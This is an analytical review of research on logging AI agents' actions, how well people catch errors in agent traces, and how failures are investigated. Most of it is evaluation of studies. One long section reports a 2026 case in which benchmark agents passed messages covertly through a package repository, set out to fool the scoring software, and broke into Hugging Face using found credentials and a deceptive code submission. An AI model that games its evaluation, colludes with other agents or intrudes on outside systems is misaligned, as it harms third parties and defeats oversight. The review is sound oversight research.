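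Bindschaedler and colleagues log only an agent's proposed action and leave out its reasoning text. They argue that the text varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be subject to contracts that forbid logging it. Without the text, investigators lose one of the few clues to an agent's mistake.

A log could instead keep the reasoning and label it as the agent's own account, separate from tool results and outside records. Readers may need the label: when Dai and colleagues asked three AI readers which of their quotations from a record had support beyond the agent's own account, the readers overestimated the share that did by 18 to 55 percentage points.

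### Effects on reviewers' work

Catalini and colleagues expect provenance to make checking cheaper. One of the few measurements comes from Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*. They built a system that automatically compiles and checks AI bills of materials, which are inventories of the model, training data, software and settings behind a result. The system is designed for secure research environments, such as those that hold health data. They report that average analyst time per validation cycle fell by 63%, from 110 minutes to 41.

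The study does not report the number of analysts, the number of cycles or the spread of times behind this result. It compared the new system with manual logging and a conventional software inventory, but does not make clear which of the two took 110 minutes. Radanliev and colleagues credit the saving to automatic format checks, comparisons of software dependencies and searches for known vulnerabilities, so an equally detailed log that people had to check by hand might save much less. The evaluation replayed workflows under controlled conditions and used a cancer prediction model as its standard test, so it provides little evidence about checking an agent's work.

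The study also didn't measure how many errors the analysts missed before and after the change. At 41 minutes a cycle, an analyst can complete 2.7 times as many cycles in the same time, and would catch more errors per hour unless the detection rate fell below about 37% of its earlier level. A fall that large seems unlikely, but the study doesn't rule it out. The automatic search found 91.4% of vulnerabilities in a comparison with other tools, so an analyst who relied on it entirely would miss the rest. The 63% figure is a plausible estimate of the clerical time saved in one set-up, but it is weak evidence that provenance helps people catch errors.

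To reduce what reviewers have to read, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* that software record each claim in an AI-written paper separately and link it to its evidence. For example, if a draft says that a method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, the software links that claim to the relevant row of the experiment log and compares the two numbers. If the log shows a smaller gain, the software marks the claim as unsupported and stores both values. A reviewer can then list every unsupported claim without reading the hundreds of model and tool calls behind the paper.

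Software that extracts claims and matches them to experiments would direct reviewers to suspect claims. But it would miss any claim it failed to extract, and a claim correctly matched to a badly designed experiment would still appear supported.

Yin and colleagues have not measured the scheme's benefit. They write that it is useful "only if it reduces review burden", and propose having people review AI-written papers with and without the claim records. The test would compare how long reviewers took to find unsupported claims and how often they agreed on the cause of a failure. The comparison group would have the best existing records, so that the scheme was not tested against a deliberately poor log.

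### Storage, privacy and logging in tiers

The space a log takes up depends on what the software saves. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) estimates that a ten-step investigation takes about 560 kilobytes if the software saves the agent's full state at every step, and 25 to 130 kilobytes if it saves structured records instead. At 100,000 investigations a day, six months of logs would take about 10 terabytes as full states and 0.5 to 2.4 terabytes as structured records. Even 10 terabytes fits on one large hard disk, so at this scale disk space is a weak reason to discard logs. The storage method also affects size, and *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) found a 6.7-fold difference between ways of storing the same trace.

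Privacy is harder to manage. An agent that answers customers' emails may leave copies of them in its log, and storing a second copy of the log outside the company gives thieves another copy to steal. Storing only hashes there avoids this. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each event with its own key, so that an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three. This protection depends on a cooperative audit, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it.

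A company can erase personal data without breaking the log's chain of hashes. In *aiAuthZ*, the software clears the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the hashes and the decisions, and it logs the erasure itself. Readers can then tell that the contents were private and not simply missing. Whether this satisfies privacy law depends partly on what the remaining details reveal about a person. Erasure can also destroy evidence that an investigator needs later.

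In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) argues that AI research tools should log everything by default, because an agent that tries 10,000 configurations overnight works too fast for people to document its work afterwards. Mo acknowledges that such logging could burden small research groups and discourage scientists from trying unfinished ideas. To limit how much people must read, Mo would apply automatic checks to all results, have people inspect random samples and flagged items, and reserve full human review for high-stakes claims.

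Yin and colleagues propose tiered logging, with identifiers and hashes for most items and detailed evidence for selected claims. But somebody has to decide in advance which events will matter, which is difficult. When PocketOS's agent opened an unrelated file, the event would have looked minor until the agent used the token inside it. It is safer to keep a short structured entry for every action, and to keep full contents for longer when the action deletes data, spends money or sends something outside the company. The contents still have to exist somewhere, since a hash can confirm that a recovered file is the original but can't recreate a file once every copy has been deleted.

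## Whether traces help people find errors

Yin and colleagues proposed having people review the same kind of work with and without a new record. Researchers have already run similar experiments on other ways of presenting an agent's work, many with only 12 to 20 participants. A clearer display usually helped a lot when participants knew that a run had failed and had to explain why. When they had to decide for themselves whether anything was wrong, it mostly made them faster and more confident, and they caught few additional errors.

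### Three studies of one agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft tool with an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The tool's standard trace shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

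In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and reviewed its work. One task was to calculate how much a family of four visiting an aquarium four times a year would save with annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. Five of ten attempts to collect tuna appetizers from a recipe website also went wrong, as did one of nine pizza orders. In that pizza order, the log listed three items added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two.

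These results measure the person and the agent together, so they don't give a detection rate. They suggest that people easily miss a small assumption inside a sensible series of steps. Some participants noticed a warning sign but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three summaries of finished runs, which the researchers made by hand.

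| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Sound answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | The answer with a justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | What a correct answer must satisfy, and what the agent assumed | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

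Each summary came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to task difficulty. Participants' comments help explain the ranking, since people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. For example, a flowchart can show that the agent visited the right page without showing that it read the wrong price there.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. The new display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and listed the agent's assumptions below. Clicking an item took the participant to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

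| Measure | Standard trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when the participant missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. They also rejected two correct answers with the standard trace and none with the new display. The new display therefore reduced false alarms slightly but did not improve detection.

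With 12 participants, the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect on accuracy in either direction, and even the time saving could be due to chance. The most worrying result is the rise in confidence among people who missed an error, though it is barely statistically significant. The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

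Participants could use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

### Explaining a known failure

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes a debugger for coding agents that presents a run as a conversation, summarises each event in one sentence, and shows how the code changed at each step. In an experiment with twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates, half used the debugger and half used raw logs. They had 12 minutes to find a bug that had made an agent fail, and then did the same with a second agent. The debugger group succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the raw-log group in 2 of 12.

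In one of the failed runs, a tool reported success although it had never applied the agent's change to the code. AgentStepper made this easy to see because it showed the code itself. It helped much less with general understanding. On 14 questions about what another agent had done, people scored 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with logs. Average frustration was 2.4 out of 7 with AgentStepper, compared with 5.4 with logs. Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant advantage in finding the bugs, but the samples are tiny. For each bug, three of five people succeeded with AgentStepper and one of six with logs, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AgentStepper's favour about one time in five.

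VibeTrace draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people who had used coding agents ten multiple-choice questions, each about a different trace. Participants saw half the traces in VibeTrace and half in the coding tool's ordinary text log. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it.

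The largest reported gains come from *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), a study of explainable AI (XAI). Ten developers and ten people in non-technical jobs explained why coding agents had failed. Each participant saw one failure as a raw trace, one with an explanation from a general chatbot, and one with a diagram, a structured explanation and suggested fixes.

| Study | Task | Correct with ordinary log or raw trace | Correct with new display | Change in average time |
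|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and Pradel | Find the bug behind a failed run | 17% | 60% | Not reported; 12-minute limit |
| Yan and colleagues | Answer multiple-choice questions about traces | 76% | 95% | 100 to 44 seconds |
| *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, developers | Explain a known failure | 42% | 89% | 8.4 to 3.0 minutes |
| *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, non-technical staff | Explain a known failure | 18% | 76% | 12.8 to 4.2 minutes |

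In the last of these studies, the new display told participants the cause of the failure, so the test partly measured whether they could repeat what they had been told. The developers' confidence rose from 3.2 to 6.1 out of 7. The system's automatic classifier was right about the type of failure in 82% of cases, and the study doesn't report what people concluded when an explanation was wrong. A chatbot's explanation also raised the developers' accuracy, to 68%.

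Finding an error you know exists is a different task from noticing that there is one. Someone who knows that a run failed can rule out any reading of the trace in which everything went well and keep looking until they find the error. A reviewer of ordinary work has to decide when to stop looking, usually without having found anything. The reviewer can also raise a false alarm, which can't happen in a test where every run failed.

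The two abilities combine as follows:

failures explained = number of failures × share noticed × share explained once noticed

Suppose 1,000 runs contain 20 failures and reviewers notice 60% of them, or 12. At the success rates in Hutter and Pradel's experiment, they would explain about two of the 12 with raw logs and seven with AgentStepper. The tool would help the team that repairs the agents, but the other eight failures would go unnoticed either way.

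Errors can also be so common in a test that people expect them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates check worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Some saw plain text, and others saw one of three interactive displays. Accuracy was 73.5% with plain text and 85.6% with the best display, which drew the steps as a graph. However, nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%.

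A better measure is how often the students identified the faulty step, which rose from 66.1% to 85.2%. Layout therefore seems to help people locate a mistake among four to seven steps when mistakes are common. The time per solution fell from 65 to 58 seconds, but this difference could be due to chance. The study provides little evidence about reviewers who find one error in 50 items and have to read a trace of several hundred steps for each item.

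Some evaluations don't measure error detection. In *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), five researchers rated a graph display of repair agents' traces as easier to scan and more efficient than raw logs. Those ratings are useful to the designers, but people can feel better about a display even when it doesn't help them detect errors, as happened in the Magentic-UI study.

### Evidence and highlights

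Other designs emphasize the evidence for an agent's answer more than the steps it took. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a display that reproduces the web pages an agent relied on and highlights the relevant parts. Users can scroll, click and search within those pages. In an experiment, 14 people checked four answers with this display and four with an ordinary chat display that had source links. Both displays included a step-by-step record. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer themselves.

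With the new display, the average time for correctly completed tasks fell from 168 to 130 seconds. Participants completed half of these tasks without leaving the display, compared with 2 of 42 with the ordinary one, where they often repeated the agent's search in a browser. Overall accuracy was 82.1% with the new display and 75.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the new display and 17 of 28 without it. Their confidence rose far more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7.

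Highlights can also make people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link facts in a model's reasoning to the question it was answering. People took about 47 seconds to judge an answer with highlights, nearly 25% less than without them. They accepted more of the correct answers (84.5% compared with 78.8%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones, as one would expect if the highlights simply made answers look more credible. By contrast, detailed accounts made some of Chen and colleagues' AI overseers reject sound work more often.

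*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which reports a much larger project at Google DeepMind, tested how well people and an AI fact-checker could judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of people working without help was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

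The researchers then tried ten kinds of assistance. Search results and selected quotations worked best, raising overall accuracy to 91.3%. Since the AI's share of the work had not changed, this implies that people with evidence got about 85% of the difficult sentences right. When the display also included the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. A reviewer who sees a verdict can agree with it without deciding whether the quotation supports the sentence.

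As people gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. This makes the other experiments harder to interpret, because most lasted about an hour and involved people who had never used the display before. A design that helps newcomers may not help a professional reviewer in their third month of using it.

### Missing steps and agreement

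The conflict between understanding a system and catching its mistakes predates AI agents. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomised experiments in which 3,800 people saw a statistical model's predictions, with its workings either visible or hidden. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at anticipating its predictions. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake by the model, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

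Readers of written reasoning can also overlook a missing step, because there is nothing on the page to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture with a short scenario, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers left some explanations intact and planted one flaw in each of the others. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

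| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Estimated share who noticed the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 28% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 63% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 60% |

The last column allows for people who would have said "yes" anyway:

share who noticed = (share who said yes − 15.5%) / (100% − 15.5%)

If groundless suspicion was equally common for every kind of reasoning, more than two thirds of readers did not notice a missing step. Omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six models. In the PocketOS case, the agent never confirmed that the volume belonged to the staging environment. A trace would show the deletion command, but the reader would have to think of the check that should have come before it.

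A list of requirements could help with this, since the reader can compare the trace against it. In the Magentic-UI studies, one participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. But somebody has to write a good list, and an AI that omits a step from its work may also omit it from the list.

People who agreed with the AI's verdict were less likely to report an error in its reasoning. The correlation was −0.29, and −0.45 for people who said they would trust the system. Park and colleagues conclude that agreement weakens scrutiny. That is plausible, but participants answered the question about errors first, so finding a flaw may have made them less willing to agree. The evidence on tone is better because the researchers randomly assigned the tone each participant saw. Confident wording such as "it is evident that" reduced the odds of reporting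 an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, while agreement and trust hardly changed.

### AI critiques and labels in code review

A critique from a second AI may not help people find serious errors, even though, unlike the agent's own account, its purpose is to find fault. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, so counting every error equally would make this look like an improvement. They also saved no time and did not become more confident. The AI reviews redirected the developers' attention and may have taken up time they would otherwise have spent looking for more serious problems.

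A label can also change what reviewers look for. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, 12 of 32 reviewers applied different criteria to code labeled as AI-written. Reviewers who trusted AI expected fewer logical errors and more problems of quality or consistency. One test manager paid little attention to AI-labeled code unless there was time to spare. Reviewers who distrusted AI looked harder for logical errors. A provenance log that identifies a work's author may therefore improve or weaken the review, depending on what the reviewer already believes about AI.

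### Approval habits

Permission prompts provide some evidence of how people behave outside these experiments. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask users for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97% and reported that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

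A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may pay more attention to plans than to commands, or they may find more to disagree with in a plan.

A better test is to plant a command that nobody should approve. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

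The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But knowing that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, might have made them more careful. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That gives it a commercial interest in the comparison, but even three times the testers' detection rate would be poor.

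The testers would also have added little as a second check. The automatic check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers had refused only six of those, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A permission prompt shows a single action, so it is about the shortest trace possible, and in this test the danger was visible in the text. Participants in the Magentic-UI experiment had far more to read, yet they caught 54% of the errors. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the Magentic-UI participants knew they were supposed to judge whether an answer was correct, while the testers were trying to get coding done. Detection rates from experiments in which people look for errors therefore probably overstate how often people catch errors when approving actions in everyday work.

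### Speed, detection and confidence

Several designs seem to make checking faster. The new Magentic-UI display would increase the number of errors caught per reviewer-hour by about 5%, entirely because reviewers would work faster. The display in *HANSEL* would increase it by about 29% from speed alone, or 44% if the two additional corrected answers reflect a real effect. The highlights in *HoT* would allow about 32% more checks an hour, but each check would catch a smaller share of the errors. These gains depend on reviewers using the time they save to check more work. If a team has a fixed amount to review and finishes early, it misses at least as many errors as before.

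The evidence for better error detection is narrower. AgentStepper, VibeTrace and the structured explanations helped people understand or diagnose failures, and the mathematics displays helped students locate frequent errors. Among experiments in which people judged work that might well be sound, accuracy improved most clearly when Jain and colleagues supplied evidence without a verdict, but that improvement disappeared with practice. AI critiques increased detection only for minor problems in code.

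Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether a trace helps them find errors. It rose with both the Magentic-UI display and the one in *HANSEL*, although neither produced a clear increase in errors caught. An organisation that chose a trace viewer by asking reviewers how sure they felt could easily pick one that makes them more confident when they are wrong.

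## Whether records shorten the investigation of a failure

Clearer displays helped people most when they already knew that a run had failed. Investigators start with that knowledge, but an investigation can last weeks and draw on records from several companies. The best-controlled measurements come from studies of ordinary software, because researchers can give programmers the same bug with and without a useful log. The evidence on AI agents comes mainly from one large case, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

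### Log messages and diagnosis time

In *Be Conservative* (2012), Yuan, Park and colleagues studied a random sample of 250 failures that users had reported in five widely used programs, including the Apache web server. In 57% of the cases, the program had logged nothing about the failure. Where it had logged something relevant, developers produced a correct fix about 2.2 times as fast. The missing message would often have been easy to write. In 154 cases the program had detected an error before the failure became visible, but in 46 of those it did not log the error.

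One of these cases involved squid, a program that relays web traffic. Its developers exchanged messages with a user 45 times without learning why the server kept running out of file handles. They then added a line to log a connection failure that the program already checked for, and quickly found the cause.

Failures that leave a message may also be easier to fix for other reasons, so Yuan and colleagues ran an experiment. They built a tool that adds log messages wherever a program detects an error, and asked 20 programmers to fix five real failures. For each failure, a randomly chosen half of the programmers had the added messages. Programmers took 10.4 minutes on average with the messages and 25.7 without them. The researchers stopped each attempt at 40 minutes and counted unfinished ones as 40, so the true reduction in time may be larger than the measured 60%.

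The messages helped more with some failures than with others. They cut the time spent on a Squid bug that participants couldn't reproduce by 72%. They cut it by 74% when Apache failed to open a file because of a typing error in its settings, which some programmers without the message mistook for a fault in the code. But they made no statistically significant difference to the time spent on an Apache crash that participants could reproduce and examine with a debugger.

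The saving would be smaller than 60% over a realistic mix of failures, because some failures already have a relevant message and the tool can't add one to others. The tool raised the share of failures with a relevant message from 41% to 79%. If the experiment's averages applied to all failures, the average diagnosis time would fall from 19.4 minutes to 13.6, or by about 30%.

A more recent experiment found a large effect on accuracy. In *ConfLogger*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2025) asked participants to identify the wrong setting behind each of five failures. One group had logs with added messages about settings, and the other had the official documentation. The group with logs took 18.7 minutes for the whole test and scored 15.4 points out of 25, while the group with documentation took 23.4 minutes and scored 4.4. That is roughly 6 minutes for each correct diagnosis with the logs and 27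 with the documentation. However, the experiment didn't test ordinary logs, and some of the added messages gave participants the answer by naming both the faulty setting and the right value.

### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their full account of this "flash crash" on 30 September, almost five months later. Their staff had to combine data from many exchanges and brokers, which did not identify customers and orders in the same way.

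In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that tracks each order for US stocks and options from when a broker receives it until it is executed or cancelled. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020, ten years after the crash. By the mid-2020s the central system cost more than $200 million a year to run, not counting brokers' own reporting costs. That was several times the estimate in the plan the SEC approved in 2016.

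It is much less clear how far the system has shortened inquiries. SEC staff used its data to study the extreme trading in GameStop shares in January 2021 and published their report that October. Those nine months were longer than the wait for the flash crash report, but the staff were answering different questions, and the time to publication includes months of drafting and review. Regulators can now query one database instead of asking each firm for its records, which ought to save weeks. A convincing test would compare the hours staff spent reconstructing similar events before and after 2020.

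### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the Hugging Face case. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs were unintentionally impossible to break into that way.

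OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all downloaded software through the same internal package repository. Some agents stuck on impossible tasks found they could create folders there and use the folder names as messages. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research prototype, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

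Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to OpenAI's package repository |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic causes an outage; OpenAI investigates, replaces the repository and restarts its experiments |
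| 8 July | An agent opens the main message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet |
| 11 July | Agents read files on Hugging Face's servers and later run their own code there |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stop at about the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
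| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face investigated first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had AI agents read its entire log of the attacker's actions, more than 17,000 events. The Stack reported that commercial models did not work for this because their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. It disclosed the attack three days after locking out the attacking agents.

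Hugging Face's log did not show whose agents had attacked it. The agents had used a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, so Hugging Face contacted Modal to have it shut off. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert pointed to unusual activity on 19 July, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own the next day. For the week after the attack ended, Hugging Face had a log of what the attacker did and OpenAI had transcripts showing who the attacker was, but nothing linked the two records.

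### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of key actions, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI initially planned one two-day visit, but added two more of the same length after the investigators reported gaps in the data.

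| Visit | Transcripts supplied | Limit on tokens per minute | Estimated coverage of the agents' activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | 40 million | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | 180 million | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | 400 million | A little over 90% |

OpenAI also supplied 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files, because the agents had to split a file across hundreds or thousands of folder names. Reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis and estimate that it used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $22,000 for each person-day the three people spent on site.

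The token limit mattered because the transcripts were so long, many of them running to several million tokens. If they averaged two million, the full set would contain 2.6 billion tokens, which would take a person about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years, to read. A model could go through it in 65 minutes at 40 million tokens a minute, or in six and a half minutes at 400 million. The investigators eventually searched the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour, so the higher limit would have cut the minimum time for those searches from 13 hours to 78 minutes. On a two-day visit, that would leave more time to follow up on the results.

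### Tracing messages and rebuilding the sequence

The investigators' most useful method was to match messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. Many messages are unintelligible by themselves because they are abbreviations strung together with underscores. Investigators can see from the writer's transcript what the agent was trying to do when it posted a message, and from a reader's transcript whether the message changed what that agent did next.

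This let Wijk and colleagues trace the attack to its origin. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had founded the board asked whether anyone had credentials for a restricted dataset it had found on Hugging Face. A day later, an agent called 38148c found some and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent discovered that uploading a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server return unrelated files. Another agent reproduced the trick and shared it, and hundreds then dropped other projects to join. The combined records show that the attack grew out of the first agent's request as other agents came across it. From Hugging Face's log alone, an investigator might have inferred a single well-organised attacker with a plan.

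Matching messages to transcripts also let the investigators measure how much they were missing. They picked 100 messages at random and had an AI reader search for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93, a likely author for six more, and no author for one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their final set wrote well over 95% of the messages. A sample of 100 is also consistent with a share of about 95%, but either way the set was far more complete than the earlier one.

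Rebuilding the sequence took more ingenuity, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover the times of individual actions within the available time and computing budget. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. They estimated the times of the actions in between by assuming that every step took equally long:

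estimated time = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the number of steps from t₁ to the action. If an agent saw the clock at 10:00 and again 60 steps later at 10:30, the 20th step after 10:00 would have happened at about 10:10.

To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the test favours stretches where known times are close together, and the worst estimate was about nine hours out. The estimates are accurate enough to establish which day a project began, but they could put two actions in the wrong order where an agent rarely saw a clock. For example, the investigators couldn't tell whether some apparent early discoveries came before the one that other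 agents copied.

### What slowed the work

The choice of transcripts caused the longest delay. OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. This was a sensible way to find the most dramatic runs, but it leaves out agents that contributed in less obvious ways, and outsiders can't tell how many. When the investigators tried to trace 15 messages about the attack during their second visit, they found authors for only three. OpenAI later found authors for six.

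OpenAI selected the third set by a much simpler rule. It searched the benchmark runs between 7 and 13 July for the name of the storage location that served as the message board, and supplied every match. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They could now state what was in the set and check it against the board.

The fuller set of transcripts corrected a basic misunderstanding. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage of some shared project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had taken over the founder's work and coordinated hundreds of other agents. A report based on the earlier transcripts would have missed one of the main organisers.

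The investigators asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI replied that reconstructing all of it would take substantial extra time, and chose to proceed with what it had already supplied. Twelve days later, it provided a set that was narrower than the request but nearly complete for the investigators' purposes. If OpenAI had been able, on the first day, to list every run that touched the message board, the investigators might have saved up to two weeks.

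Even the final transcripts had gaps. Some ended early, and others lacked stretches of activity because the agent's computing environment had reset to an earlier state and wiped the recent record. One agent noticed messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. Agents also sent some messages outside the main board, though OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of their messages within the package repository. Some agents had altered parts of their own records, but the cases investigators found were small and obvious tests.

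Even with all this material, Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. They suspect an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget at that moment. The agents' transcripts don't show the cause, but OpenAI's system for running experiments might have a log that does.

### Relying on AI to read the evidence

GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all of the reading, often with one copy of the model directing many others. For each of the twelve searches, it went through every transcript, picked out relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI reader then studied the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, and wrote a report.

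These reports came to well over a thousand pages. Reading a thousand pages of 500 words each takes about 33 hours, and checking them takes far longer because a quoted line of an agent's reasoning rarely makes sense without the steps around it. The investigators checked as much as they could and deferred to the AI on much of the rest. They did not have time to read much of what the AI wrote about large joint projects or the structure of the agents' teams.

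The investigators discovered some of the AI readers' errors late. One reader had left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another had reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI reader then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem.

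Such errors are unsurprising given how AI readers perform on naturally occurring failures. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and although the investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, they couldn't rule it out. A model from another company would have been a useful check on the most important findings.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' mistakes and written more useful reports, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Both judgements are plausible. The AI made it possible to search everything, but the investigation's reliability still depended on how much three people could check. That is a reason for anyone planning a similar inquiry to ask fewer questions and use some of the time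 saved to verify the answers.

### Scope, redaction and access

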